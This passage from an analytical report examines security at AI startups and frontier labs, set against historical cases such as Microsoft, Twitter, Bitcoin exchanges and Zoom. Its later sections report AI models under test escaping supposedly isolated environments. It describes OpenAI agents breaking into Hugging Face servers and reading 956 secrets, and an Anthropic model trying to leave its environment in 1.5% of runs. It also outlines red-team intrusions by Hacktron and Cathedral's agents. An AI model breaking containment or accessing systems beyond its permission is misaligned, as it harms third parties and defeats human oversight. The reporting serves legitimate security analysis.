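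Studies of ISO 27001 offer little more evidence. A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators found mixed effects on their technical security. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that share prices rose after 111 companies announced certification, while Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security*, found that prices fell in an international sample. Share prices reflect what investors think of a certificate, including its cost, so neither result shows whether certification prevents breaches.

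The evidence about the controls themselves is better. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a compulsory Israeli government survey. It asked firms which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had recently had to deal with a cyberattack. Firms with more measures reported more attacks, partly because many had added measures after being attacked.

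To avoid this problem, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which affects how many measures a firm has but should not affect attacks in any other way. The variable was whether a firm had fully followed a 2017 government security directive, which was issued before the attacks in the survey. Among the 993 firms that knew of the directive, those that had fully followed it used an average of 15.8 measures, and 42% of them had dealt with an attack. The others used an average of 14.7 measures, and 49% had dealt with one. If the extra 1.1 measures account for the whole 7-point difference, each measure lowered the chance of an attack by about 6 percentage points.

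The researchers' full model also accounts for firms' size, industry and use of cloud services. By its estimates, adopting the six most basic measures, including two-factor login and regular software updates, cuts the riskiest firms' chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

This estimate is reliable only if the assumption behind the instrument holds. A firm that carefully follows a government directive of more than 140 pages is probably careful in other ways too, so the study may attribute the effects of that general caution to the particular measures. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with, not just successful ones. Still, the results suggest that basic controls help when firms use them. An honest audit that leads a firm to adopt those controls could therefore reduce breaches, but a report that merely says the controls exist would not.

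### A useful minimum or a distraction

The case for certificates is strongest at small firms with no security routines. Preparing for an honest audit forces a startup to decide who closes the accounts of departing employees, who reviews access and who responds to an intrusion. The firm also has to keep doing this work, because the next audit will check it again. Many startups would put it off if no customer demanded a certificate.

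Critics object that getting certified takes time away from improving security. DeepDelver's account partly supports this. Each employee spent about two hours on Delve's tasks, including taking screenshots of laptop settings. The company adopted policies it knew to be false because rewriting them would have taken a week. Delve's software then used those policies to answer security questionnaires from prospective customers.

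That example is mainly evidence against dishonest or careless audits. Honest audits can also take time from more useful work, if a startup's only security engineer spends a month collecting evidence instead of replacing old tokens. This matters only to the extent that the engineer would otherwise have done that work, and many startups would not have had a security engineer without the audit. Certificates therefore seem worth having as a minimum for young firms, as long as customers do not treat them as proof of good security.

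A certificate also becomes less useful for telling firms apart as more firms get one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of mature firms and 90% of immature firms have a SOC 2 report. If a buyer initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be mature or immature, seeing a report raises the probability that it is mature only from 50% to 51%. A missing report is more informative, raising the probability that the firm is immature from 50% to 67%.

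### What buyers can ask for instead

A buyer can learn much more from the full Type 2 report than from a badge on a supplier's website. The buyer should check whether the report covers the product being bought and which of the supplier's own suppliers it leaves out. A few recorded failures with credible explanations can be reassuring, because they suggest that the accountant actually tested the controls. If a fast-growing startup's report records no staff changes and no departing customers, the buyer should ask why.

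Buyers can also investigate the auditor. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends asking for the accounting firm's latest peer review and asking whether the firm has ties to a compliance vendor. Anyone can look up a firm's peer review status in the AICPA's database. A large buyer that holds several reports from the same auditor can compare them, as the new guidance tells peer reviewers to do.

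When a supplier will hold especially valuable data, the buyer can request a broader examination called SOC for Cybersecurity. It normally covers the supplier's whole security programme rather than one system, and the supplier remains responsible for controls that its own suppliers carry out. The examination costs more and is probably unrealistic for a startup with 15 employees.

For a small supplier, a few direct requests may be more useful than a certificate. When prospective customers asked DeepDelver's employer for its penetration test report, they found that none existed. A buyer could also ask which credentials can reach its data and when the supplier last replaced each one. The buyer could then time how long the supplier takes to cancel a test key on request.

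## How earlier technology booms compare

Buyers who ask hard questions are one source of pressure on young firms to improve their security. Other technology companies have also grown faster than their security, and enough time has passed to see what made them improve and how long it took.

### Microsoft and the worms of 2001

Microsoft had been selling software for 26 years when Code Red and Nimda struck its products in 2001. Both were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer largely by themselves. The internet's growth, rather than Microsoft's own, had exposed the company by letting strangers reach Windows computers from the mid-1990s onward.

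Microsoft's security staff had little power at the time. Christopher Budd joined the company's security response team in April 2001. In BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012), he recalls that the team belonged to the Windows Server marketing department because no other department saw the value of fixing reported flaws. Product groups resisted so often that the team kept a list of their excuses, including that nobody had found a flaw so far, so nobody would.

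The worms gave Microsoft's customers a reason to leave. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that a senior analyst at Gartner, a research firm for corporate buyers, recommended considering alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) says that the company paused work that October on .NET, its new platform for internet software, to train the developers and search for flaws.

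In January 2002 Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told all employees in a memo that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". His reasons were partly commercial, as he warned that people would not use the company's other work unless they trusted it. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints the full memo. Redmondmag's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) relays a report that Microsoft would stop developing new operating system software for all of February and send 7,000 programmers to security training.

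Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) urged readers to wait for evidence, and the early results were poor. Within two years, the Slammer and Blaster worms did more damage than those of 2001. According to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, the company did not launch its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of required steps for building software, until July 2004. Engineers had to take yearly training and work out in advance how an attacker might misuse their product. A central team outside the product group reviewed the software before release.

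Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, the first system built with most of these steps, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. The company's yearly total fell from 72 bulletins in 2002 to 45 in 2004. Bulletin counts are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how hard researchers look for flaws and how many flaws Microsoft covers in each bulletin. Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* calls the results encouraging but too early to be conclusive.

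David Weston, who began at Microsoft as a tester trying to break into Windows, writes in Microsoft's history that he stopped assuming a company should keep hiring security engineers until its security improved. He came to think there would never be enough of them, and that good security depends on good engineering by everyone else. If he is right, a low security ratio matters less at a firm whose ordinary developers do much of the security work.

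### Twitter and the order that followed

Twitter was less than three years old when hackers twice gained administrative control of it in 2009. In January, one hacker used a program to try thousands of passwords on the login page until it found an administrator's, a common lowercase dictionary word. Intruders then sent fake messages from about nine accounts, including Barack Obama's. In April, another hacker broke into an employee's personal email, found two old passwords and guessed the current one from them.

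The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Twitter with misleading users about how well it protected them. According to the FTC, Twitter had not limited failed logins or restricted administrative controls to employees who needed them. In March 2011, the FTC finalised a settlement that barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading users about security. It also required a security programme, with an independent assessment every other year for 10 years. Twitter did not admit to breaking the law.

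The order was still in force in July 2020, when a 17-year-old and his friends phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be the company's IT support and asked for their passwords. A few complied, which let the hackers take over the accounts of Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. Twitter then hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security researcher, to run security, and dismissed him in January 2022.

Zatko's lawyers sent regulators a complaint that July. Whistleblower Aid's *Protected & Sensitive Whistleblower Disclosure* (2022) alleges that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees could access live systems and user data, and that Twitter had more than 40 security incidents in 2020, 70% of which involved faulty access controls. It also alleges that experienced colleagues told Zatko the company had never complied with the 2011 order. ABC 17 News reported that Twitter pointed to the outside audits it had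 filed under that order.

Zatko had a grievance, and his allegations are not findings. But the 2020 attack is well established. It succeeded because too many employees' passwords gave access to too much, a weakness the FTC had described a decade earlier. Twitter's audits are not conclusive either, since audits can miss such faults.

In May 2022 the FTC also announced a $150 million penalty because Twitter had used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertising. Twitter accepted a new order, which its successor, X Corp., has asked the FTC to lift. The FTC (2026) asked for public comment on the petition, in which X Corp. argues that everyone responsible for the failures has left and that it has since built a world-class data-protection programme. X Corp. (2026) also appeals to US policy on AI. In a letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) objects that, if the petition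 succeeds, any company could escape an order by changing its name.

### The Bitcoin exchanges

Bitcoin exchanges, where customers swap ordinary money for the cryptocurrency, are especially useful for comparison because researchers counted the firms that avoided trouble as well as those that closed or were breached. *Beware the Middleman* (Moore and Christin, 2013) uses trading data on 40 exchanges, the earliest of which opened in April 2010. By January 2013, 18 had closed and nine had suffered a publicly known breach.

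Five of the nine breached exchanges closed (56%), compared with 13 of the other 31 (42%). After adjusting for trading volume and national regulation, Moore and Christin estimated that a breach more than doubled an exchange's risk of closing at any given time. With so few exchanges, though, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 13% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

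Popularity had a clearer effect. Each doubling of an exchange's daily trading was associated with a 16% lower risk of closing but 67% higher odds of a breach. The researchers estimated that an exchange open for a year had a 20% chance of a breach if it traded 275 bitcoins a day and a 70% chance if it traded 5,570. Busier exchanges probably closed less often because they earned more in fees, and were breached more often because they held more for thieves to take.

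Customers could easily lose everything, because nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment. Of the 11 exchanges for which Moore and Christin found evidence about repayment, six claimed to have repaid their customers and five had not. Mt. Gox, by far the busiest exchange, survived a breach in 2011, and the researchers' model gave it about half the typical risk of closing. It collapsed in early 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins.

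Security at the exchanges then improved slowly. *From Hodl to Heist*, a study of 36 breaches, found that relatively lax security had made all but three possible. The amounts stolen and the number of exchanges that shut down afterwards were falling, but exchanges were still less secure than other financial firms. Governments had also stepped in by then. In 2017, Japan, where Mt. Gox was based, began requiring exchanges to register.

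### Zoom in 2020

Zoom's user base grew from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic moved work and school online. Its main security failings began before this growth. The FTC alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a meeting can unlock, while keeping keys that could have given Zoom access to the meetings. The FTC also alleged that Zoom left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days.

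In 2018 Zoom secretly installed a program on users' Macs that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's browser and could reinstall Zoom after a user had deleted it. In July 2019 it became public that the program could give hackers access to webcams, and Zoom fixed the flaw almost immediately, according to Fortune (2020). Rapid growth therefore did not cause these problems, though it put far more people at risk and brought far more scrutiny.

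Public criticism led Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, to freeze work on all features unrelated to privacy, safety or security for 90 days from April 1, 2020. Zoom recruited Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos, as an adviser and formed a council of other companies' security chiefs (Zoom, 2020). By the end of the freeze, it had released more than 100 features, including stronger encryption and meeting passwords on by default, according to CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards*. TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone* notes that Zoom was still preparing a promised transparency report.

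*FTC settles with Zoom over security shortcomings* (Bushell-Embling, 2021) reports that the FTC announced its settlement that November, after the 90 days were over, and made it final in February 2021. Zoom had to assess its risks every year, check software updates for flaws and have an outside assessment every two years. Two of the five commissioners dissented. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the settlement gave nothing to the users Zoom had misled. The order may have helped Zoom keep up its improvements, but public criticism had already forced the fastest ones.

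### The open databases of 2017

The earlier cases most similar in cause to AI companies' open databases happened in 2017. That January, criminals searched the internet for MongoDB databases that needed no password, wiped tens of thousands of them and left ransom notes. In June, a researcher found that a political contractor had left data on about 198 million US voters in an open Amazon storage area.

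The owners had little in common except unsafe settings, and much of the lasting improvement came from their suppliers, who changed default settings in ways that protect even customers who never think about security. In late 2017, MongoDB changed its software so that a new database accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless the owner changes the setting. Amazon began blocking public access to all new storage areas by default in April 2023, about six years after the worst publicity.

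### How long improvement took

| Case | When the failure became public | What pushed firms to act | Time to the main reforms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About six years after Windows users began going online in large numbers | Worms, and customers considering rivals | Three years from Code Red to compulsory rules | Microsoft |
| Twitter | Two and a half years after launch | The FTC | 26 months to a final order, with later compliance in dispute | FTC; Whistleblower Aid |
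| Bitcoin exchanges | 14 months after the earliest exchange opened | Thefts, closures and later regulation | Several years, and incomplete | Moore and Christin; *From Hodl to Heist* |
| Zoom | About three months into its boom | Public criticism, then the FTC | 90 days for most product changes | CRN India |

The times differ partly because the companies had different tasks. Zoom could change the default settings of one product in a few weeks, whereas Microsoft had to change how thousands of engineers worked. AI companies need both kinds of change. A hosting platform can set an expiry date on its tokens in an afternoon, but it takes much longer to build a routine that finds every token, including forgotten ones. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by Microsoft's timetable AI companies are not unusually late.

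### Whether AI startups are repeating the exchanges' early years

AI startups resemble Bitcoin exchanges more than they resemble Microsoft. Like the exchanges, many inexperienced AI firms entered a new market at once with assets that thieves could quickly turn into money. A stolen model key is a little like a stolen bitcoin, because nobody can recover the computing time once the thief has used it. Ordinary lapses caused most of the known breaches in both industries. If popularity attracts attackers to AI startups as it did to the exchanges, the most successful startups will have the most breaches, and many weaker ones will run out of money before attackers notice them.

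Startups now have much better security tools, which probably prevent many mistakes. An exchange in 2011 had to build much of its own security, while an AI startup can rent a login system, an encrypted store for its secrets and servers that someone else keeps up to date. These tools help less when the safe setting is optional, as with the access rules that app developers forget to write. Renting them also concentrates risk in shared suppliers such as Railway.

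The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Microsoft, Twitter and Zoom are in this comparison because their failures were famous, so they can't show how often fast-growing firms fail. The exchange study is better in this respect because it includes exchanges with no publicly known breach, which make up 31 of its 40. Fortune's *Risk of Bitcoin hacking is real* (2016) cites a survey of older institutions, in which more than half of 46 securities exchanges had experienced a cyber attack. Some of those attacks may have failed, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the nine breached Bitcoin exchanges, but it suggests that security problems aren't all due to a firm's youth.

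The exchanges also lost money that could be counted. If an exchange's bitcoins are gone, it can't pay its customers, and anyone can follow the coins on Bitcoin's public ledger. A startup whose training data has been copied still has the data and can carry on as before. The AI companies' breach record is therefore probably less complete than the exchanges' was, which weakens the comparison. A firm that can survive a theft without anyone noticing also has less reason to prevent the next one. Theft of model keys is easier to notice because someone is billed for their use.

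### What is different now

AI startups can hold other companies' data and secrets from their first months. Twitter in 2009 mostly held its own users' messages, whereas Fireworks, four years after it was founded, had access to data belonging to Uber, Cursor and Notion. But business customers are better placed than Twitter's users were to demand proof of good security before they hand anything over.

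Retraining programmers, as Microsoft did, would also help less at a company where AI writes most of the code, and improving the AI tool might help more. After the 2001 worms, the team behind one of Microsoft's compilers, which turn programmers' code into working software, began looking for ways to add defences automatically. Developers could later block whole classes of attack by turning on a few settings. Similarly, AI coding tools could be designed to write access rules into every new app unless the user objects. But errors in a popular tool are also more dangerous, because they end up in thousands of apps.

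AI companies may also have less time to learn. Microsoft took two and a half years to get from Gates's memo to compulsory rules, and two major worms hit its software during that time. Attackers now use AI to find weak targets, so a startup may have less than a year before it is attacked. Defenders have AI tools too, and it is not yet clear which side gains more. A small startup with nobody assigned to security will gain little from a tool that finds flaws, because somebody still has to fix them.

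AI companies can't recall some of what they hold, including their models, once someone has copied it. By contrast, Microsoft could send out a corrected version of Windows, Twitter could reset passwords, and an exchange with enough profit could repay its customers. The problem isn't entirely new, since private messages can't be recalled either. But the earlier firms learned largely from their failures, which is a poor way to learn security when a single theft can't be undone.

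### Whether time is enough

The earlier cases suggest that time alone does little to improve security. Zoom misdescribed its encryption for about four years before criticism forced a change. Microsoft's security team knew that product groups were ignoring flaws, but could not make them listen until the worms threatened sales and Gates backed the team. The market did not reliably drive careless exchanges out of business either, since low trading volume predicted closure much better than a breach did.

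These cases can't prove that pressure is necessary, because a company that quietly fixes its security leaves little evidence for historians. Anthropic may be a partial counterexample. In 2026 it halted most feature work after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, although it was also about to sell shares to the public and had investors to consider.

The kind of pressure on a company also matters. Microsoft and Zoom feared losing customers, and the person in charge at each stopped work on new features. Twitter was under a legal order and had regular audits, but it had much less reason to fear that users would leave over security, and its access controls failed badly in 2020. A large customer that is ready to cancel its contract may therefore do more to improve security than a regulator that checks paperwork every other year.

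Ordinary immaturity therefore explains much of the AI companies' security record, but they are unlikely to outgrow it without outside pressure. Business customers can apply much of that pressure where their own data and keys are at risk, and suppliers can help by making safe settings the default. Both have less reason to protect a lab's model weights. A customer might lose nothing if thieves copied the model it uses, so pressure to protect the weights has to come mainly from investors, who would lose money, and from governments worried about how thieves might use them.

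## Whether frontier labs do better than startups

Investors and governments have more reason to worry about a theft at OpenAI or Anthropic than at a small app maker, and these labs have far more money to prevent one. They can also hire security specialists whom a startup with 15 employees could not attract or afford. If these advantages improve security, labs should have fewer ordinary lapses than startups, notice intruders sooner and lose less to them.

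The opposing hypothesis is that labs are no better, because they have grown as fast as startups and have more to defend. An example with invented numbers shows how much the second point matters. Suppose each outside business application connected to a firm's systems has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in. A startup with 20 applications then has about an 18% chance of an intrusion in a year, and a lab with 200 has about an 87% chance. To match the startup's 18%, the lab would have to cut the risk from each application to about 0.1%. A lab can therefore protect each system better than a startup does and still have more intrusions.

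### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board that a hacker had got into an online forum where staff discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker took details about the design of its AI but did not reach the systems that hold its code and user data, according to Digital Trends. There is no public account of how the hacker got in, who noticed or how long that took.

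OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual with no foreign ties. The New York Times made the breach public on July 4, 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Hack Exposes Employee Forum, Raises Broader Security Concerns* (2024). OpenAI said it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. Some employees worried that a foreign government could get in the same way.

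OpenAI may have had no legal duty to announce the theft, but anyone who felt reassured in early 2024 because they knew of no intrusion there was mistaken.

### Two accidental releases at Anthropic

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its coding assistant, that included a file meant for debugging. Anyone could use the file to reconstruct the program's 512,000 lines of source code, according to *Anthropic Double Breach* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied. An outside researcher announced the discovery the same day, and copies of the code spread across GitHub within hours.

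Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is fair, since no intruder was involved and the file contained no model weights or customer data. The release also revealed unannounced features, and CPO Magazine reports that it showed what information the tool can send back about its users. Digital Applied argues that attackers can now find weaknesses in the tool more easily. This is plausible, but attackers could already, with more effort, study the working copy that every user had installed.

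Five days earlier, a badly configured content management system had left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public (Shazhaev, 2026, *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*). The files included drafts about Mythos, a model the company had not yet announced. Anthropic closed access after Fortune's reporters told it about the files.

Two accidental publications in a week suggest that Anthropic did not reliably check what it was about to make public. Such a check takes little work, since a program can compare the files in each software release with an approved list and stop the release if it finds anything new. Anthropic had plenty of money and specialists but still missed both mistakes.

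### Hacktron's intrusion into OpenAI

Researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, broke into OpenAI on July 25, 2026, and described how they did it that September in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). They began with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. An image-handling component in that software was missing a fix that its developers had made the year before. A flaw in OpenAI's own login system then let the researchers use their control of the forum to take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to it.

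Several of those accounts belonged to OpenAI employees and gave access to internal code. To prove this, the researchers proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's main code repository and then stopped. They had started examining the forum's image uploads less than 72 hours earlier. They found the flaw in the image component with help from Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

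The researchers reported the problem two to five hours after getting into the forum, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report, which is fast, particularly on a Saturday. But the vulnerability was still open at least three and a half hours after the report, when the researchers demonstrated their access to employees' accounts. OpenAI is not publicly known to have noticed the intrusion itself, though it had little time to do so.

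OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. It said the award was only for the login flaw, because its bug bounty programme excluded the forum that Discourse hosted. Companies often exclude suppliers' servers, which they may have no right to let outsiders attack. Criminals ignore such limits, however, and this route began on the forum, which OpenAI had told researchers to leave alone.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

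In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral's four founders used to work at the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body that no longer exists.

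Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that they entered a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the data there included business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic says the agents did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

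The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and did not disclose all its testing. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as it could. Both had something to gain from their version, since a new security firm benefits from a dramatic finding and Anthropic was about to go public. But they agree that an outsider got into internal systems through suppliers' software, which is the most important point.

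Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. This counts in its favour, but "some" implies that other activity went unnoticed. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, adds that Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws. It also quotes Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding startup Cognition, who considers outside applications connected to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

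According to Anthropic, the same researchers had earlier tried for several days to break into its own software and failed. If so, that software is much harder to break into than the software Anthropic buys from others. Hacktron also began with a supplier's software. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group on the chat platform Discord had gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected users. One member of the group was connected to an Anthropic supplier.

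### Test environments that were not sealed

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had reached the systems of outside companies. Nobody had attacked either lab. The security failure in both cases was one of isolation, the practice of keeping a test environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. Anthropic's case also involved a failure to manage a supplier.

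The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the security company Irregular, left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they were offline. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The fault had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

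In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first review had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved only seven test runs, so they were rare. But anyone could have caught the fault before the first run by trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment. Anthropic has since set requirements for its testing partners.

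OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's technical report on what went wrong. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.

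The agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, in early July, according to Reuters reporting carried by CTech. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code collections. OpenAI also said four accounts at four other services were involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). On July 19, more than three weeks after the alert, agents began an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that gave them administrator-level access to part of its cloud. They could read 956 stored secrets.

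OpenAI's monitoring tool worked, but the company apparently had no firm rule about what to do next. If a rule had required staff to stop the test after any unexpected internet access, the outcome would not have depended on the judgement of whoever was on call. OpenAI concedes in its report that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that the testing vendor Irregular was involved in incidents at all three companies. Irregular's involvement can't fully explain what happened at OpenAI, whose own staff saw the warnings. Specialists also seem to find it difficult to isolate models during tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced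 models, documented 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests. Even so, experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) considered the weaknesses in the labs' test environments preventable.

### What Axios counted as tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, explains that the figure covers episodes in which a model did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as trying to get around a restriction. Some happened in real use and others in internal tests, including tests in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. The figure is therefore not a count of break-ins at the labs. It includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to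 have harmed anyone.

The labs run so many tests that even a low rate of model misbehaviour produces a large total. Anthropic reported that in one experiment, where the task could not be completed from inside the test environment, its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave that environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts without any outsider being involved.

Counting these episodes as intrusions would be like counting a car maker's crash tests as road accidents. It would also count some intrusions more than once, since a single intrusion can involve many episodes. The Hugging Face case, for example, involved hundreds of agents. A few of the episodes should count as security incidents because someone's data got out or someone's systems were entered. For instance, OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government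 website. Such cases should be counted individually, but the unnamed sources who gave the figure of tens of thousands of episodes did not say how many were of this kind.

### Labs and startups side by side

| Incident | Way in | Who found it | Time to detection | Known loss | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Details of AI designs | Press report, about 15 months after staff were told |
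| Anthropic, Claude Code, March 2026 | None needed (packaging error) | Outside researcher | Apparently hours | Source code | The researcher, then Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Hacktron, July 2026 | Supplier's forum software, then OpenAI's login system | The researchers themselves | Reported within 2 to 5 hours | Access to staff accounts and internal code | The researchers, 7 weeks later |
| Anthropic and Cathedral, October 2026 | Suppliers' business software | Cathedral, and partly Anthropic's monitoring | Partly detected before Cathedral's report | Internal business data and some account records | Cathedral, confirmed by Anthropic |
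| OpenAI test environment, 2026 | Agents got out from inside | OpenAI staff, then a monitoring tool | First signs about a month before the June alert | 956 secrets readable, outside firms affected | OpenAI, 5 days after Hugging Face's alert |
| Anthropic test environments, 2026 | Internet access left on by mistake | Anthropic's later review | About 3 to 7 months | Outside firms affected | Anthropic |
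| Mercor, 2026 | Tampered version of LiteLLM | Not public | Not public | Unconfirmed, up to 4 terabytes according to a gang | Confirmed to a reporter, with few details |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Its own internal credentials, then a cloud provider | Its own staff, in the first intrusion | Not public | Customers' data and parts of their model weights | Company notices, later expanded |
| Lovable, 2026 | Access reopened by a software change | Outside researchers | Up to 2 months | Users' code and chats readable | Company, after first calling it intentional |

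### Configuration and detection

The labs do not look better than the startups at basic configuration. Anthropic accidentally put files online twice in a week, and its test machines had internet access they should not have had. At OpenAI, a flaw in the login system let someone who broke into a help forum take control of employees' accounts. Lovable's reopened chats and Zeabur's forgotten tokens were similar ordinary lapses. The labs may well make fewer mistakes per system, as the example of 200 applications allows, but none has published figures that would show it.

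Detection times vary at least as much within each group as between frontier labs and startups. Railway noticed its intruder within hours, while WorkOS took days. Anthropic caught part of Cathedral's activity quickly but took about seven months to find the oldest isolation failure, longer than the average in IBM's survey. CTech quotes a critic who was particularly concerned that neither lab seemed to have detected its incidents as they happened.

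Anthropic had the evidence in its records during those months, but nobody had searched them for signs of internet access. It had at least kept the records, so in August it could still find an incident from January.

### Containment, response and candour

Labs appear to do better than startups at limiting how far an intruder can get after the first break-in. Attackers who broke into Fireworks reached customers' datasets and parts of their model weights. In the three known intrusions by outsiders at the labs (the staff forum, Hacktron and Cathedral), nobody is known to have reached weights or copied customers' conversations.

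Part of this difference comes from who broke in. Criminals attacked Fireworks and probably Mercor, and they take what they can sell. Hacktron's researchers could have gone on to read OpenAI's internal code or data in the other services connected to employees' accounts, but they chose not to, so the small loss in that case isn't evidence that OpenAI's barriers worked. OpenAI's test agents kept going and got as far as administrator-level access.

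The labs' clearest advantage is in how they respond to reported problems. OpenAI fixed its login flaw within a day, whereas many of Wiz's warnings about leaked keys went unanswered. A small company can be fast too, as Northflank was. The labs have a bigger advantage in the investigation that follows. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records and give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its staff and documents. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September while it worked on safeguards. Few startups have the resources to do either. OpenAI's handling of the June alert shows that these resources don't help if the person on call decides nothing is wrong.

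The labs have become more candid since 2023. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year, but in August 2026 it published a detailed report on its own missed warnings. Mercor has said far less about its breach, though Railway and WorkOS were also open about theirs. But the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complains in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's reply in August did not explain when staff must escalate incidents to the company's leaders or report them to the government.

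A company deserves less credit for candour when the news is about to come out anyway. Hugging Face had already raised the alarm when OpenAI admitted responsibility, and Cathedral had already shown a newspaper its draft report. Anthropic's announcement of the fourth isolation failure is better evidence of candour, because no outsider had reported the failure. But Anthropic found it while gathering records for METR, which might have found it later.

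### Whether the comparison is fair

Frontier labs' fame attracts people looking for flaws. Hacktron's team spent months looking for them at frontier AI companies in particular, and with the same effort it might have got into most startups too, perhaps sooner. The labs also publish test results and records that nobody expects from a firm like Lovable. Both differences would make the labs' record look worse than a startup's even if their security were equal.

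Attacker strength is more difficult to adjust for. The known intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic were an apparent lone hacker, two small research firms and a group of Discord users, so it is hard to attribute the labs' known incidents to unusually strong attackers. Labs are also obvious targets for foreign intelligence services, which have more skill and patience than the gangs that sell stolen model keys. Attackers this capable may have failed, or they may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

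The startups in the table are not typical either, because they were included for their well-known incidents. Most startups have no known breach, and some of those surely have good security. So few cases support only the narrow conclusion that OpenAI and Anthropic respond to reports and investigate failures better than most startups could. Nothing public shows that they prevent ordinary mistakes better.

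### Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek

Most of what is known about security at frontier labs concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, and their record may not apply to the others. The Decoder reports that a misconfigured test environment at Meta gave one of the company's models internet access, and the model then exploited flaws in a connected service. Meta made much the same mistake as Anthropic and its partner, despite having decades of experience running large systems.

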